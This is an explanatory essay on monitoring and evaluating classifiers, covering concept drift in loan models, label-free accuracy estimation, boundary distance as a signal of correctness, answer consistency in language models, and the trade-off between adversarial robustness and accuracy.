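Suppose a bank's model decides 1,000 applications a month, approving 600 and refusing 400. Of the approved borrowers, 540 repay, and of the refused applicants, 360 would have defaulted. The model is right in 900 cases, an accuracy of 90%.

Then a recession begins. The next 1,000 applications contain the same figures as before, because nobody has lost a job yet. But over the following year many of the borrowers lose their jobs, and only 240 of the 600 approved loans are repaid. As before, 360 of the refused applicants would have defaulted. The model is now right 240 + 360 = 600 times, so its accuracy has fallen to 60%.

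The robustness score is the same in both months. It depends on the model and the applications, and neither has changed, so every application is as far from the boundary as before. (The genetic search is random, so the reported score might move slightly.) The model's confidence and the fairness and explainability scores are also the same. If the bank had the new labels, the ATX would fall by a quarter of 30 points, or 7.5. Without them, the performance score stays at the last measured 90 and the ATX doesn't change.

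A change like this in the relation between inputs and outcomes is called concept drift. It can also have causes other than the economy. *Evidence Sufficiency Under Delayed Ground Truth* (2026), a preprint on monitoring, describes attacks in which fraudsters change their methods but leave the distribution of inputs unchanged.

Solozobov deliberately created concept drift in data on 1.37 million loans from Lending Club, an American lender. He ran four monitors that don't use labels: one for the inputs, one for the model's scores, and two for its uncertainty. When he altered the inputs, the monitors changed sharply. The population stability index, which compares two distributions bin by bin, rose by up to 1.84 for the inputs, and practitioners commonly treat 0.2 as a sign of drift. When he altered only the relation between inputs and outcomes, none of the four monitors changed at all in any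 period. This was inevitable because the monitors don't use the outcomes, and he presents it as a check on the logic rather than a discovery. He did not test counterfactual distance, but the same logic applies because it doesn't use the outcomes either.

In practice, a recession would probably also change some of the applications, and the score might then move. But an average distance can miss even a change in the inputs. In the first section, one version of the bell-curve example had its boundary wrongly placed at +2. Suppose its applicants are all at x = 3.5 one year and all at x = 0.5 the next. Both groups are 1.5 from the boundary, so the average distance is the same. But the first year's approvals are right 99.9% of the time, and the second year's refusals only 27%. Counting approvals would have exposed the change, because the approval rate falls from 100% to zero.

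False alarms are also possible. In the version with the correct boundary and a random 20% of outcomes reversed, suppose all the applicants move from a distance of 2 to 4. The average distance doubles, but accuracy rises only from 79% to 80%. Solozobov cites a study of supply-chain models by Eck and colleagues in which every drift test gave a statistically significant result, but none of the results mattered in practice.

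### What unlabelled data cannot determine

Would a cleverer summary of the inputs do better than an average distance? In general it can't. The accuracy of a classifier f on new data is

accuracy = Σₓ p(x) · P(y = f(x) | x)

where p(x) is the share of new cases with input x, and the second factor is the chance that the classifier's answer is the true one for that input. Unlabelled data reveal the first factor. They contain no information about the second unless one assumes something about how it relates to the past. In the recession example, p(x) was the same in both months and the second factor fell.

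Garg, Balakrishnan and colleagues (2022) prove this as a theorem in *Leveraging Unlabeled Data to Predict Out-of-Distribution Performance*. Suppose we know everything about the old data, including the labels, and about the new inputs. We can then work out an arbitrary classifier's accuracy on the new data if and only if our assumptions allow only one relation between the new inputs and their labels. Anyone who knew that relation could also build the best possible classifier, so Garg and colleagues conclude that finding the accuracy is, in general, as hard as finding the best classifier.

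Either of two assumptions would be enough to estimate the model's accuracy on new data without new labels. The first is covariate shift, in which the mix of inputs changes but the chance of each outcome for a given input does not. If the old data also contained every kind of input found in the new data, one can reuse the old labelled cases and give more weight to those that have become more common. The second is label shift, in which the share of each class changes but the mix of inputs within each class does not. One can then estimate the new shares from the new inputs and reweight the classes in the old data.

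These assumptions can lead to opposite conclusions from the same data. Suppose a bank has 1,000 old loans, half of which were repaid. A high income was recorded for 450 of the 500 borrowers who repaid and 200 of the 500 who defaulted. The model approves only applicants with a high income, so it was right about the 450 high-income borrowers who repaid and the 300 others who defaulted, which is 750 loans, or 75%. The share of applicants with a high income was 65% in the old data and is 80% in the new data, where nobody knows yet who will repay.

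Under covariate shift, 450 out of every 650 people with a high income still repay, and 300 out of every 350 people with a low income still default. The new accuracy is 0.8 × 69.2% + 0.2 × 85.7% = 72.5%.

Under label shift, 90% of those who repay still have a high income, as do 40% of those who default. For 80% of applicants to have a high income, 80% of applicants must be people who will repay. The new accuracy is 0.8 × 90% + 0.2 × 60% = 84%.

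So the model has become either worse or better, depending on which kind of shift occurred. Covariate shift would be plausible if the bank had started advertising in richer neighbourhoods, and label shift if fewer people of every kind were defaulting and the applicants' incomes reflected that. The bank can't tell from the applications alone which shift occurred. Garg and colleagues give a similar example with bell curves and prove that no single method can be right under both assumptions.

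### How well label-free estimates do

Some label-free methods still estimate accuracy quite well when their assumptions roughly hold. Garg and colleagues proposed one called average thresholded confidence (ATC). Suppose a model gets 900 of 1,000 labelled test cases right. ATC finds the threshold that the model's confidence exceeds in exactly 900 of those cases, say 0.62. If its confidence exceeds 0.62 in 840 of the next 1,000 unlabelled cases, ATC estimates that the model gets 84% of them right.

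One could do the same with counterfactual distance. In a linear model with two classes, distance and confidence rank the inputs the same way, so the estimate would be identical. This would be better than monitoring the average distance, because the threshold comes from labelled data and the result is an accuracy instead of a score out of 100. But the estimate would still have been 90% throughout the recession.

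In the 2022 experiments, one version of ATC estimated an ImageNet classifier's accuracy with an average error of 0.8 percentage points on photographs that other people had collected or drawings of the same objects. Averaging the model's confidence gave an error of 6.0 points. ATC did much worse when the new images showed subgroups of a class that were missing from the training data, with an average error of 11.4 points on one such benchmark and 18.3 on another.

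More recent tests have found a similar pattern. *Label-free estimation of clinically relevant performance metrics under distribution shifts* (Flühmann, Bissoto and colleagues, 2025) compared several estimators that use a classifier's confidence, testing them on classifiers trained to find three conditions in chest X-rays. The estimates of accuracy were off by an average of 0.7 percentage points on new images from the same collection, and by about 5 points on images from other collections. A 5-point error might be tolerable for detecting a fall in accuracy from 90% to 60%, but not from 90% to 87%.

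Flühmann and colleagues then changed the data in controlled ways. In one test, they added white bars to the sides of some images so that the classifier learned to associate the bars with disease. As they made that association less common in the test images, accuracy fell. The estimates fell too, but they still overstated the classifier's performance.

Another test varied the share of patients with fluid around the lungs from 5% to 95%, starting from 38% in the original data. All the estimators performed poorly. This kind of change, called label shift, alters the probability that a given image shows fluid. If an image has a 50% chance of showing fluid when 38% of patients have it, the chance falls to about 8% when only 5% do. A classifier that gives the image the same confidence in both cases will be badly calibrated in the second. This fits an earlier finding in *Confidence-based Estimators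 for Predictive Performance in Model Monitoring* (2024) that the errors of such estimators often rise with the model's calibration error.

For tabular data like the bank's, *Estimating Model Performance Under Covariate Shift Without Labels* (Białek, Kivimäki and colleagues, 2025) reports that a method built for binary classifiers estimates performance accurately. It also argues that detecting drift is a poor way to measure its effect on performance. The method assumes covariate shift. According to *Counterfactual Model Testing Under Distribution Shift* (2026), this is still the usual assumption, and most studies have examined one source of change at a time, although a real change in the population can coincide with a fault in the data.

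Estimating one model's accuracy as the data change is a different task from ranking several models on the same data, and *Confidence and Dispersity as Signals* (2025) evaluates the two separately. Certifai's documentation recommends one score for both, but a method that does well at the first may not do well at the second.

A bank that doubts the assumptions can check a sample of real outcomes. If it follows up 100 randomly chosen loans, the repayment rate among them will usually be within 10 points of the true rate. That would be accurate enough to detect the drop in the recession example, where repayment among approved borrowers falls from 90% to 40%. The bank would still have to wait for the loans to mature, though missed payments would give an earlier, partial answer.

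### Accuracy and robustness in EU guidance

Article 15 of the EU's AI Act covers accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity together, but Spain's AI supervision agency, AESIA (2025), treats accuracy and robustness as separate requirements and has a guide for each. The guides are not legally binding, and AESIA plans to update them as European standards develop. According to the robustness guide, one aim of robustness is to preserve the accuracy that a system achieved in training, testing and validation, especially on inputs that were not in those datasets but are within the system's intended domain. A provider must therefore measure accuracy before it can show that the system preserves it. The guide also notes that robustness is often considered one component of reliability.

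AESIA's example of a robustness test starts with an image that a classifier correctly identifies as a car. The test might require the classifier to give the same answer when the image is rotated by 5 degrees. Certifai's score, by contrast, also counts inputs that the model classified wrongly.

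## Image classifiers: whether inputs far from the boundary are classified correctly more often

Certifai averages the distances of correct and incorrect predictions together. A researcher with labelled test data can separate them and check whether a single model is right more often on inputs far from its boundary. Image classifiers usually are, and this is the strongest evidence for treating distance as a sign of correctness.

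### Ten groups of test images

Qin, Wang and colleagues (2020), in *Improving Calibration through the Relationship with Adversarial Robustness*, trained a network on each of three collections of photographs: CIFAR-10 (10 classes, such as cats and trucks), CIFAR-100 (100 classes) and ImageNet (1,000 classes). The networks' accuracies were 91.4%, 79.2% and 77.7%, respectively. For every test image, the researchers ran the Carlini–Wagner attack, which uses the network's gradients to look for the smallest change, in Euclidean distance, that alters the predicted class. They then ranked the images by the size of the change it found and divided them into ten equal groups.

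Accuracy and average confidence both rose with distance on all three datasets. But the ImageNet network misclassifies 22.3% of its test images, and each group contains only 10% of the images, so many of its errors must lie outside the group nearest the boundary. On the boundary itself, a network gives its top two classes equal probability, so we might guess that about half of the predictions in the nearest group are right. That group would then contain 5 of the 22.3 percentage points of error, and the other nine groups would contain more than three-quarters of all the errors. On CIFAR-10, where the network is wrong only 8.6% of the time, the same guess would put more than half of the errors in the nearest group.

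Average confidence was higher than accuracy in every group. The calibration error was generally largest near the boundary and close to zero for the most distant images. A two-class model can be overconfident near the boundary because its confidence, though lowest at the boundary itself, can rise very quickly on either side. In a linear model like the bank's, the confidence at a distance of 0.1 is 0.55 if the weight vector has length 2 and 0.98 if it has length 40. A deep network's confidence can rise as quickly as in the second case around some images, and the network will then be very confident about an image that a slight change would move across the boundary.

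ImageNet was a partial exception, because the classifier was relatively well calibrated on the images nearest the boundary. Qin and colleagues suggest that the larger training set may have reduced overfitting, but they did not test this.

They also trained several copies of each network from different random starting points and measured how much the predicted probabilities varied between copies. For example, if five copies give a class probabilities of 0.9, 0.9, 0.8, 0.5 and 0.4, the mean is 0.7 and the variance is 0.22/4 = 0.055. On all three datasets, the average variance was much higher for groups of images near the boundary. Retraining presumably moves the boundary a little, so the images close to it are the most likely to change class. Some copies must be wrong when they disagree about an image's class, but all of them may be wrong even when they agree.

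### From distances to better calibration

Qin and colleagues used these results to train better-calibrated networks. Ordinary training labels a picture of a cat as 100% cat. Label smoothing, an existing technique, moves a small share ε of the label to all Z classes equally:

smoothed label = (1 − ε) · original label + ε/Z

With ten classes and ε = 0.2, the target becomes 82% for cat and 2% for each other class, which discourages extreme confidence. Qin and colleagues chose a different ε for each of ten distance groups. After every pass through the training data, they compared confidence with accuracy in the matching group of labelled validation images. If confidence exceeded accuracy, they lowered the target for that group in proportion to the gap.

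With a larger network on CIFAR-10, this reduced the expected calibration error from 2.49% to 0.64%, compared with 1.07% for ordinary label smoothing. On CIFAR-100 the error fell from 6.11% to 2.27%, compared with 2.76% for ordinary label smoothing. Accuracy hardly changed.

Emde, Pinto and colleagues (2024) later found, in *Towards Certification of Uncertainty Calibration under Adversarial Attacks*, that a classifier's confidence in an image can change a great deal even when its predicted class does not. They altered ImageNet pictures by at most 2/255 of the range of each pixel value, while requiring the predicted class to stay the same. Their most damaging attack lowered the probability of the true class, which makes a network less confident when it is right and more confident when it is wrong. The calibration error of a standard network rose from 3.70% to 47.23%, with no change in accuracy.

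This attack requires the true labels. A version that lowers the network's confidence in whatever class it predicts doesn't require them, and still raised the error to 25.17%. A network with adversarial training, which uses deliberately altered images to make predictions harder to change, did better under attack. Its calibration error rose from 9.03% to at most 13.54% for changes of this size. So a long boundary distance guarantees that small changes won't alter the predicted class, but they can still alter the confidence.

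### Searching quickly for the boundary

If errors tend to lie near the boundary, a person could check every prediction whose distance falls below some threshold. Yan and Weng (2025) tested this use of distance in *RAT*. They measured the size of a change to a picture by the largest amount it adds to or subtracts from any single pixel value, so changing every value by 0.001 counts as the same size as changing one value by 0.001.

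A tool that checks every prediction has to be fast, so Yan and Weng search in only one direction. They calculate how changing each pixel value would affect the network's loss, the measure of error used in training. For this calculation, they treat the predicted class as the true label, which a user wouldn't have. They then move every pixel value up or down by the same amount, whichever way increases the loss.

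Yan and Weng's slower method uses a binary search to find how far to go in this direction. It doubles the step until the predicted class changes, then repeatedly halves the range in which the change occurs. For example, if the class is the same after steps of 1 and 2 but different after a step of 4, the search tries 3, and then 3.5 if the class is still the same. In the experiments, the search ran the network forwards 25 times per image.

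The faster method runs the network forwards only twice, once on the original image and once after a small step of 0.01, and assumes that the scores go on changing at the same rate. For example, suppose a network gives a picture these scores:

| Class | Original score | Score after a step of 0.01 |
|---|---|---|
| Cat | 6.0 | 5.8 |
| Dog | 4.0 | 4.1 |
| Truck | 1.0 | 1.8 |

Dog is 2 points behind cat and gains 0.3 per step of 0.01, so it would catch up after 2/0.3 = 6.7 steps, a distance of 0.067. Truck is 5 points behind but gains a whole point per step, so it would catch up at 0.05. The estimated boundary distance is 0.05, and the class on the other side is truck, although dog had the second-highest score. In general, if hᵢ is the score of class i, h′ᵢ is the rate at which it changes, and ŷ is the predicted class, the estimate is

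distance ≈ minᵢ (h_ŷ − hᵢ) / (h′ᵢ − h′_ŷ)

where i runs over the classes that are gaining on the predicted one. (The paper prints the denominator with the opposite sign. This looks like a slip, since it would pick out the classes that are falling behind.)

The formula also shows why distance and confidence can rank images differently. An image classifier's confidence is usually its softmax probability, which depends only on the gaps between the scores. Distance also depends on how quickly those gaps close as the image changes. Two images with identical scores get the same confidence, but if the gap closes five times as fast for one of them, its estimated distance is a fifth as long. The two rankings matched in the bank's linear model because the gap closes at the same rate for every applicant. In a deep network the rate can vary between images, so distance could provide information that confidence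 doesn't, or it could just be a noisier version of confidence.

### Distance compared with softmax confidence

Yan and Weng compared distance and softmax confidence by AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen correct prediction scores higher than a randomly chosen wrong one. On CIFAR-10, with a standard WideResNet-28 network, the AUROC was 0.926 for distance measured by binary search and 0.898 for softmax confidence. The gap is larger than the standard deviations over three runs (0.005 for distance and 0.012 for softmax), so distance seems somewhat better at picking out errors on this network.

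The distance score's lead over a better-tuned confidence score is less clear. ODIN, an older method that rescales the network's scores before calculating the softmax probability, reached an AUROC of 0.913. But Yan and Weng's main measure is the area under the risk–coverage curve, which is the error rate among the highest-scoring predictions, averaged over every possible cut-off. ODIN did best on this measure, with 0.35% against 0.41% for distance and 0.44% for plain softmax, though it has two settings to tune on labelled images and the distance method has one.

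Yan and Weng then trained networks to make distance more informative. Their method, Radius Aware Training (RAT), adds an altered version of each training image. If the network classifies the image correctly, the alteration makes the task harder, which pushes the image away from the boundary. If the network misclassifies it, the alteration makes the task easier, which draws the image towards the boundary. RAT raised the AUROC for distance on WideResNet-28 from 0.926 to 0.959. How well distance indicates correctness therefore depends partly on the network's training.

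The fairest comparison between the two scores is on the same network. All five networks in this table had the special training. The last two columns give the share of correct predictions a user would have to flag to catch 95% of the wrong ones, so lower is better.

| Dataset and network | Accuracy | AUROC, distance | AUROC, softmax | Correct but flagged, distance | Correct but flagged, softmax |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
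| CIFAR-10, WideResNet-28 | 97.6% | 0.959 | 0.937 | 13.7% | 33.8% |
| CIFAR-10, ResNet-110 | 95.7% | 0.948 | 0.941 | 16.6% | 19.9% |
| CIFAR-100, WideResNet-28 | 82.1% | 0.893 | 0.894 | 34.3% | 36.1% |
| CIFAR-100, ResNet-110 | 76.4% | 0.864 | 0.869 | 43.8% | 44.7% |
| ImageNet, ResNet-50 | 77.3% | 0.847 | 0.868 | 53.1% | 47.4% |

Distance performs better than softmax on CIFAR-10. On CIFAR-100 the difference is small, and each score is better on one of the two measures. On ImageNet softmax is better on both measures, and the AUROC gap of 0.021 is far larger than the variation between runs.

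Yan and Weng report that their method beats earlier confidence scores on every dataset and network. On ImageNet, only the special training combined with softmax does so, with an AUROC of 0.868 compared with 0.864 for softmax on a standard network. Distance does worse than either. Yan and Weng don't explain why. Pixel distance may be less informative when there are 1,000 classes, or the quick search may estimate it poorly on larger pictures. A slower search on ImageNet would help distinguish between these explanations.

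Distance helps predict errors, since even the lowest AUROC in the table is far above 0.5. But the results don't support replacing confidence with distance in general.

### Errors far from the boundary

Even with an AUROC of 0.926, finding errors by their distance from the boundary takes a lot of checking, because errors are so rare on CIFAR-10. Out of 10,000 images, the standard WideResNet-28 gets about 9,755 right and 245 wrong. An AUROC of 0.926 means that, on average, 7.4% of the right predictions lie nearer the boundary than a given wrong one. A reviewer who started at the boundary and worked outwards would therefore pass an average of about 720 correct predictions before reaching a given error. Ranking by softmax confidence instead would raise this to about 1,000.

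Very different distributions of errors could also produce the same AUROC of 0.926. All 245 errors could lie at a moderate distance, each with about 720 correct predictions nearer the boundary. Or 209 could lie closer to the boundary than every correct prediction, with the other 36 spread out like the correct ones. In the second case, distance wouldn't distinguish those 36 errors from correct predictions, and about 18 of them would be farther from the boundary than the median correct prediction.

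A large gap between typical distances also doesn't rule out errors far from the boundary. On a smaller network, Yan and Weng found that the median distance was about five times as long for correct predictions as for wrong ones, but the AUROC for telling them apart by distance was only 0.829.

The last columns of the table are more useful for choosing a threshold. On the specially trained WideResNet-28, 240 of every 10,000 predictions are wrong. To catch 228 of them, a reviewer would also have to check about 1,335 correct predictions. Of the 8,437 unchecked predictions, 12 would be wrong, or about one in 700. This could be worth the extra checking if errors have serious consequences.

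Distance is less useful for finding errors on ImageNet. Catching 95% of the errors by distance means checking about 6,260 of every 10,000 predictions, including more than half of the correct ones. About 114 errors remain among the 3,740 unchecked predictions, or one in 33, which is still much lower than the overall error rate of nearly one in four.

Yan and Weng also looked only at predictions with a high softmax probability, where errors are hardest to spot. Every score became worse at separating correct predictions from errors as they raised the minimum probability, but distance declined the least. Some overconfident errors apparently lie close to the boundary, as expected given how steeply confidence rises there. Distance might therefore be more useful as a second check on confident predictions than as a replacement for confidence. But neither score would catch a confident error far from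 the boundary.

### Corrupted images

All the results so far are for test images much like the training images. Yan and Weng also used CIFAR-10-C, a set of CIFAR-10 images with 15 kinds of corruption, such as noise and blur. They tuned each method on clean images and tested it on corrupted ones. Their method had a higher AUROC than the alternatives for every kind of corruption, and flagged fewer correct predictions when catching 95% of the errors. Their method usually measures distance on a specially trained network, so part of the advantage may come from the training.

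This is encouraging, but AUROC depends only on the order of the predictions, and a network can make far more mistakes without any change in that order. Qin and colleagues found that a standard network's accuracy fell from 79.2% on CIFAR-100 to 52.0% on corrupted versions of its images, while its calibration error rose from 6.1% to 18.2%.

Suppose 98% of predictions beyond a certain distance are right on clean pictures, compared with 80% of the nearer ones. On blurred pictures, the figures might be 80% and 40%. Distance still separates the better predictions from the worse ones, perhaps even more clearly. But a user who relied on the clean pictures when deciding to accept predictions beyond that distance would expect one error in 50 accepted predictions and get one in five on blurred pictures.

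### Rewording a question to a language model

Researchers have also recently asked whether a language model's answer is more likely to be correct if it stays the same when someone rewords the question.

A rewording has to keep the meaning, so the correct answer stays the same, whereas a minimal counterfactual can alter the facts of the case, such as an applicant's income. A test usually tries a fixed set of rewordings and counts how often the answer changes. This gives a rate of agreement rather than a distance, because the test doesn't search for the smallest change that alters the answer.

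In *Same Question, Different Answers*, Faghih, Cheng and colleagues (2026) asked a language model to rewrite each question, then discarded the smallest changes by dropping any version that shared 80% or more of its words with the original. Two automatic checks removed versions whose meaning seemed to have changed, and human annotators agreed with the checks on 92% to 98% of a sample of about 1,250 pairs.

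It is also unclear what would count as a small rewording. *Hallucination-R1* (2026) compares rewordings that made a small language model fail with ones that didn't. The two groups overlapped heavily in length and grammatical complexity, so neither property would work well as a measure of distance to the boundary.

*Is This Your Final Answer?* (Wu, Jiang and Aragam, 2026) is the most direct test of whether stable answers are correct. It compares four signals that don't use the true answers. The first is agreement between answers to reworded questions. The second is agreement between answers to the identical question asked repeatedly, which can differ because language models usually pick their words partly at random. The third, the paper's own method, adds an irrelevant sentence before the question and measures how far the answers shift. For example, it puts a sentence about tourists at an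 ancient castle before a sum about visitors to Buckingham Palace. The fourth is the model's stated confidence. The table gives each signal's AUROC for correctness, averaged over 16 models.

| Benchmark | Rewording | Repeating | Added sentence | Stated confidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SVAMP (arithmetic) | 0.841 | 0.861 | 0.917 | 0.532 |
| FActScore (long factual answers) | 0.828 | 0.858 | 0.873 | 0.496 |
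| HumanEval (programming) | 0.778 | 0.812 | 0.847 | 0.528 |
| SimpleQA (short factual answers) | 0.773 | 0.792 | 0.823 | 0.490 |
| CommonsenseQA (everyday knowledge) | 0.634 | 0.643 | 0.722 | 0.542 |
| MMLU (school statistics) | 0.547 | 0.577 | 0.597 | 0.496 |

Stability under rewording does better than chance on all six benchmarks, but stability when the identical question is repeated does slightly better on every one. Most of what rewording reveals may therefore have little to do with the wording. Wu and colleagues suggest that rewording also does harm, because the model that rewrites a question sometimes accidentally changes its meaning. If the answer changes for that reason, the change doesn't show that the original answer was wrong.

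On the statistics questions, the AUROC of 0.547 is close to the 0.5 expected from chance. Wu and colleagues warn that "a model can be consistent and still wrong". They found a cluster of these questions on which models gave wrong answers that hardly changed when the researchers added a sentence, and they suggest that the models share misconceptions. These answers resemble the image classifier's errors on inputs far from the boundary.

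Faghih and colleagues graded each answer as correct, incorrect or not attempted, and recorded whether any rewording of the question changed the grade. On TruthfulQA, a set of questions that invite popular misconceptions, OpenAI's GPT-4.1 answered 76.3% of the original questions correctly. The grade changed for 22.7% of the questions it had answered correctly and for 54.2% of the rest.

Out of 405 questions, that makes about 283 with a stable grade, of which 239 were right, and 122 with a changing grade, of which 70 were right. So the original answer was right 84% of the time when the grade was stable and 57% of the time when it wasn't. This is a useful difference, but 44 of the 96 answers that weren't correct had stable grades. (Elsewhere the paper says that the grade changed for 21% of GPT-4.1's TruthfulQA questions overall. An overall rate can't be lower than the rates for both groups,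 so the two counts must use different definitions. One of them may leave out the original wording.)

On SimpleQA the relation was reversed for the smaller GPT-4.1-mini, which answered only 15.7% of the questions correctly. The grade changed for 44.2% of its correct answers and 22.6% of the others. About 12% of the answers with a stable grade were correct, compared with about 27% of those whose grade changed.

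The grading may explain part of this. If a model names a different wrong person each time someone rewords the question, the grade is "incorrect" every time and counts as stable, even though the answers vary widely. Grading requires labels, but a user could notice the disagreement without them by comparing the answers. Faghih and colleagues' figures may therefore understate how much a user could learn about wrong answers on a hard test like SimpleQA.

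## Comparing models: when a larger average distance does not mean higher accuracy

Within a single classifier, predictions far from the boundary are usually right more often than predictions near it. But robustness scores are used to compare different classifiers, each with its own boundary. A model can have a large average distance because its boundary is in the wrong place, far from most of the inputs.

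### Moving the boundary away from the data

The bell-curve applicants from the first section show how far this can go. Half of them will repay, with x centred on +1, and half will default, with x centred on −1. A model with its threshold at 0 is right about 84% of them. Its average distance is the mean of |x|, which is the same for both groups:

E|x| = √(2/π) · e^(−1/2) + 1 − 2Φ(−1) = 0.48 + 0.68 = 1.17

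Here Φ(z) is the share of a standard bell curve that lies below z.

Moving the threshold to 10 makes the model refuse practically everyone, because almost no applicant has an x above 10. The model is then correct only for the half who would have defaulted. Each applicant's distance is 10 − x, and x averages 0, so the average distance is 10.

| Threshold | Average distance | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
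| 0 | 1.17 | 84% |
| 1 | 1.41 | 74% |
| 2 | 2.08 | 58% |
| 3 | 3.01 | 51% |
| 10 | 10.00 | 50% |

A bank would soon notice a model that refuses everyone. The model with its threshold at 2 is harder to spot, because it still approves 8% of applicants. Its average distance is 1.8 times that of the best model, yet it misclassifies about 42% of applicants.

A model that always gives the same answer has no counterfactuals, so every search for one fails, and software that computes a score must handle failed searches. If the software leaves them out, this model gets no score, and if only some of a model's searches fail, its average omits the most distant inputs. If the software records a maximum distance for each failure, the score depends on the maximum chosen.

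### Adversarial training and distance

Nobody would put a threshold at 10 on purpose, but many researchers lengthen distances on purpose with adversarial training. For each training image x with label y, this method looks for the change δ, no larger than a budget ε, that most increases the network's loss L. It then adjusts the network's weights θ to reduce the loss on the altered image:

min_θ E[ max_{‖δ‖≤ε} L(x + δ, y; θ) ]

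Yan and Weng measured the effect on distance in a ResNet-18 network. They also tried the reverse, altering each training image to make it easier to classify. The distances in the table are medians, in units of 10⁻⁴.

| Training | Distance, correct predictions | Distance, wrong predictions | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 8.91 | 1.67 | 0.829 |
| Adversarial | 33.38 | 4.91 | 0.825 |
| Reversed | 2.49 | 0.45 | 0.825 |

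Adversarial training made the median distance almost four times as long for correct predictions and about three times as long for wrong ones, but distance was no better for separating the two. AUROC depends only on the order of the predictions by distance, so multiplying every distance by three would not change it. The actual increase was not quite uniform, so it may have changed the order, but not in a way that improved the separation.

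A distance cut-off that works for one of these networks could also be badly wrong for another. A distance of 4 is typical of an error after adversarial training, but after reversed training it is longer than the typical distance for a correct prediction.

On a larger network, WideResNet-28, however, adversarial training raised the AUROC for distance on CIFAR-10 from 0.926 to 0.955, much more than the variation between runs. Reversed training raised it almost as much, to 0.950. Yan and Weng give no distances for these networks, but if reversed training shortened them as it did on ResNet-18, longer distances can't be the main reason for the improvement. Perhaps training on altered images of either kind helps this network.

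Adversarial training therefore sometimes makes distance a better predictor of a network's errors, but the longer distances don't seem to cause the improvement. Neither comparison includes the networks' accuracy, so we can't tell from them whether the network with longer distances was right more often.

### Does robustness cost accuracy?

In *A Closer Look at Accuracy vs. Robustness*, Yang, Rashtchian and colleagues (2020) trained networks with and without adversarial training on four image datasets. They measured both ordinary accuracy and robust accuracy, the share of test images that a network classifies correctly and continues to classify correctly under every change up to a given size. These are the correctly classified images whose distance to the decision boundary is greater than that size. In practice, researchers test this with an attack, which may miss some changes that would have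 changed the prediction.

| Images (largest change to any pixel value) | Accuracy, standard | Accuracy, adversarial | Robust accuracy, standard | Robust accuracy, adversarial |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, handwritten digits (0.1) | 99.20% | 99.31% | 59.83% | 97.21% |
| SVHN, house numbers (0.031) | 95.85% | 91.68% | 2.66% | 54.17% |
| CIFAR-10 (0.031) | 93.81% | 83.51% | 0.00% | 43.51% |
| Restricted ImageNet (0.005) | 93.47% | 90.33% | 7.89% | 82.25% |

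On CIFAR-10, the attack fooled the standard network on practically every image it had classified correctly, and the adversarially trained network on just under half. But the adversarially trained network made more than two and a half times as many mistakes on unaltered images, so anyone who chose between the two by average distance would almost certainly have picked the less accurate one. On MNIST, adversarial training increased robustness without reducing accuracy.

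Researchers disagree about whether making a model more robust must make it less accurate. Tsipras, Santurkar and colleagues (2018), in *Robustness May Be at Odds with Accuracy*, argue that it sometimes must, and they construct a dataset where it does. Each input has one strong feature, which points to the right class 95% of the time, and many weak features, each only slightly related to the class. Suppose there are 10,000 weak features, and each independently follows a bell curve centred at +0.03 for one class and −0.03 for the other, with a standard deviation of 1. A single weak feature is almost useless, but the average of all 10,000 has a standard deviation of only 0.01, so its sign gives the right class 99.9% of the time.

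An attacker who can shift every feature by 0.06 can move that average from +0.03 to −0.03, and a classifier that relies on the average will then be wrong 99.9% of the time. The strong feature is either +1 or −1, so a shift of 0.06 cannot change its sign. A classifier that uses only the strong feature is right 95% of the time, with or without the attack.

Could some cleverer classifier have both advantages? Tsipras and colleagues prove that it couldn't. Suppose a classifier is right 99% of the time. The strong feature misleads in 5% of cases, and the classifier must get at least four-fifths of those right, which it can do only by believing the weak features instead. But by shifting the weak features, the attacker can make any of the other 95% of cases look just like these. The classifier will again believe the weak features, and this time it will be wrong at least four-fifths of the time.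 That leaves a robust accuracy of at most 19%. In general, if the strong feature is right with probability p and the classifier's error rate is at most δ,

robust accuracy ≤ δ · p / (1 − p)

Collecting more data wouldn't help, because the bound applies even to a classifier that knows the distribution exactly.

Yang and colleagues reply that real images don't have the class overlap found in Tsipras and colleagues' dataset, where the same input can belong to either class. In CIFAR-10, the closest two training images from different classes are 0.212 apart, measured by the largest difference in any pixel value. That is about seven times the usual attack size of 0.031. Yang and colleagues found similar gaps in the other three collections, after setting aside a few duplicated or very noisy images in two of them.

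If the classes are at least 0.212 apart, a perfect and robust classifier must exist. One such classifier assigns each input to the class containing the nearest possible image. If a picture of a cat is changed by 0.1, it is still within 0.1 of a cat and at least 0.112 from every possible picture of anything else, so the classifier still labels it "cat". The same argument works for any change smaller than 0.106, half the gap between the classes.

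Both proofs are correct, but neither settles what happens when someone trains a network. Yang and colleagues' classifier depends on the locations of all possible cat images, including those nobody has taken. Their adversarially trained CIFAR-10 network classified 99.84% of its training images correctly but only 83.51% of the test images, so they blame the lower test accuracy on how current methods generalise. As a partial remedy, they tried dropout, which randomly switches off parts of a network during training. On SVHN, the most robust of their networks then reached an accuracy of 94.10%, fairly close to the 96.66% of a standard network with dropout. On CIFAR-10, the gap was still at least seven points.

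The amount of training data also matters. Tsipras and colleagues found that adversarial training improved accuracy when there were few training examples, especially on MNIST, but reduced it on the full datasets. *Intriguing Properties of Robust Classification* (2024) also stresses the amount of training data, and concludes that robust classifiers that generalise well are hard to learn.

More recent work still finds that robust networks tend to be less accurate in practice. *VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026) collected 186 robust image classifiers published up to 2024 and compared nearly all of them with ordinary networks of the same or a similar design. For the usual attack sizes, the robust networks were on average 7.6 percentage points less accurate on CIFAR-10, 8.5 on ImageNet and 17.5 on CIFAR-100. For the ten CIFAR-100 networks with an exact match, the average gap was 14.0 points. Only two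 robust networks were more accurate than their match, each by about 0.4 points.

Among networks of a similar design, the more robust ones are less accurate on average, but this doesn't mean that the more robust of any two networks is the less accurate. The most robust CIFAR-10 network in Bunzel's collection has an accuracy of 93.6% and a robust accuracy of 75.3%. Both figures are much higher than those of Yang and colleagues' adversarially trained network, and the accuracy is about the same as that of their standard one. The best ordinary classifiers reach 99.5% accuracy.

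Researchers are still proposing causes of the trade-off between robustness and accuracy, and ways to reduce it. In *Robust Alignment*, Wang, Ye and colleagues (2026) studied training images so close to the boundary that a change a tenth of the usual size would fool the network. Using weaker attacks on these images during training improved the network's accuracy and barely affected its robustness, whereas using weaker attacks on the other images made it much less robust. They conclude that full-strength attacks on images near the boundary complicate the boundary for no benefit. They report that a training method based on this idea achieves a better trade-off than four standard methods and 14 newer ones.

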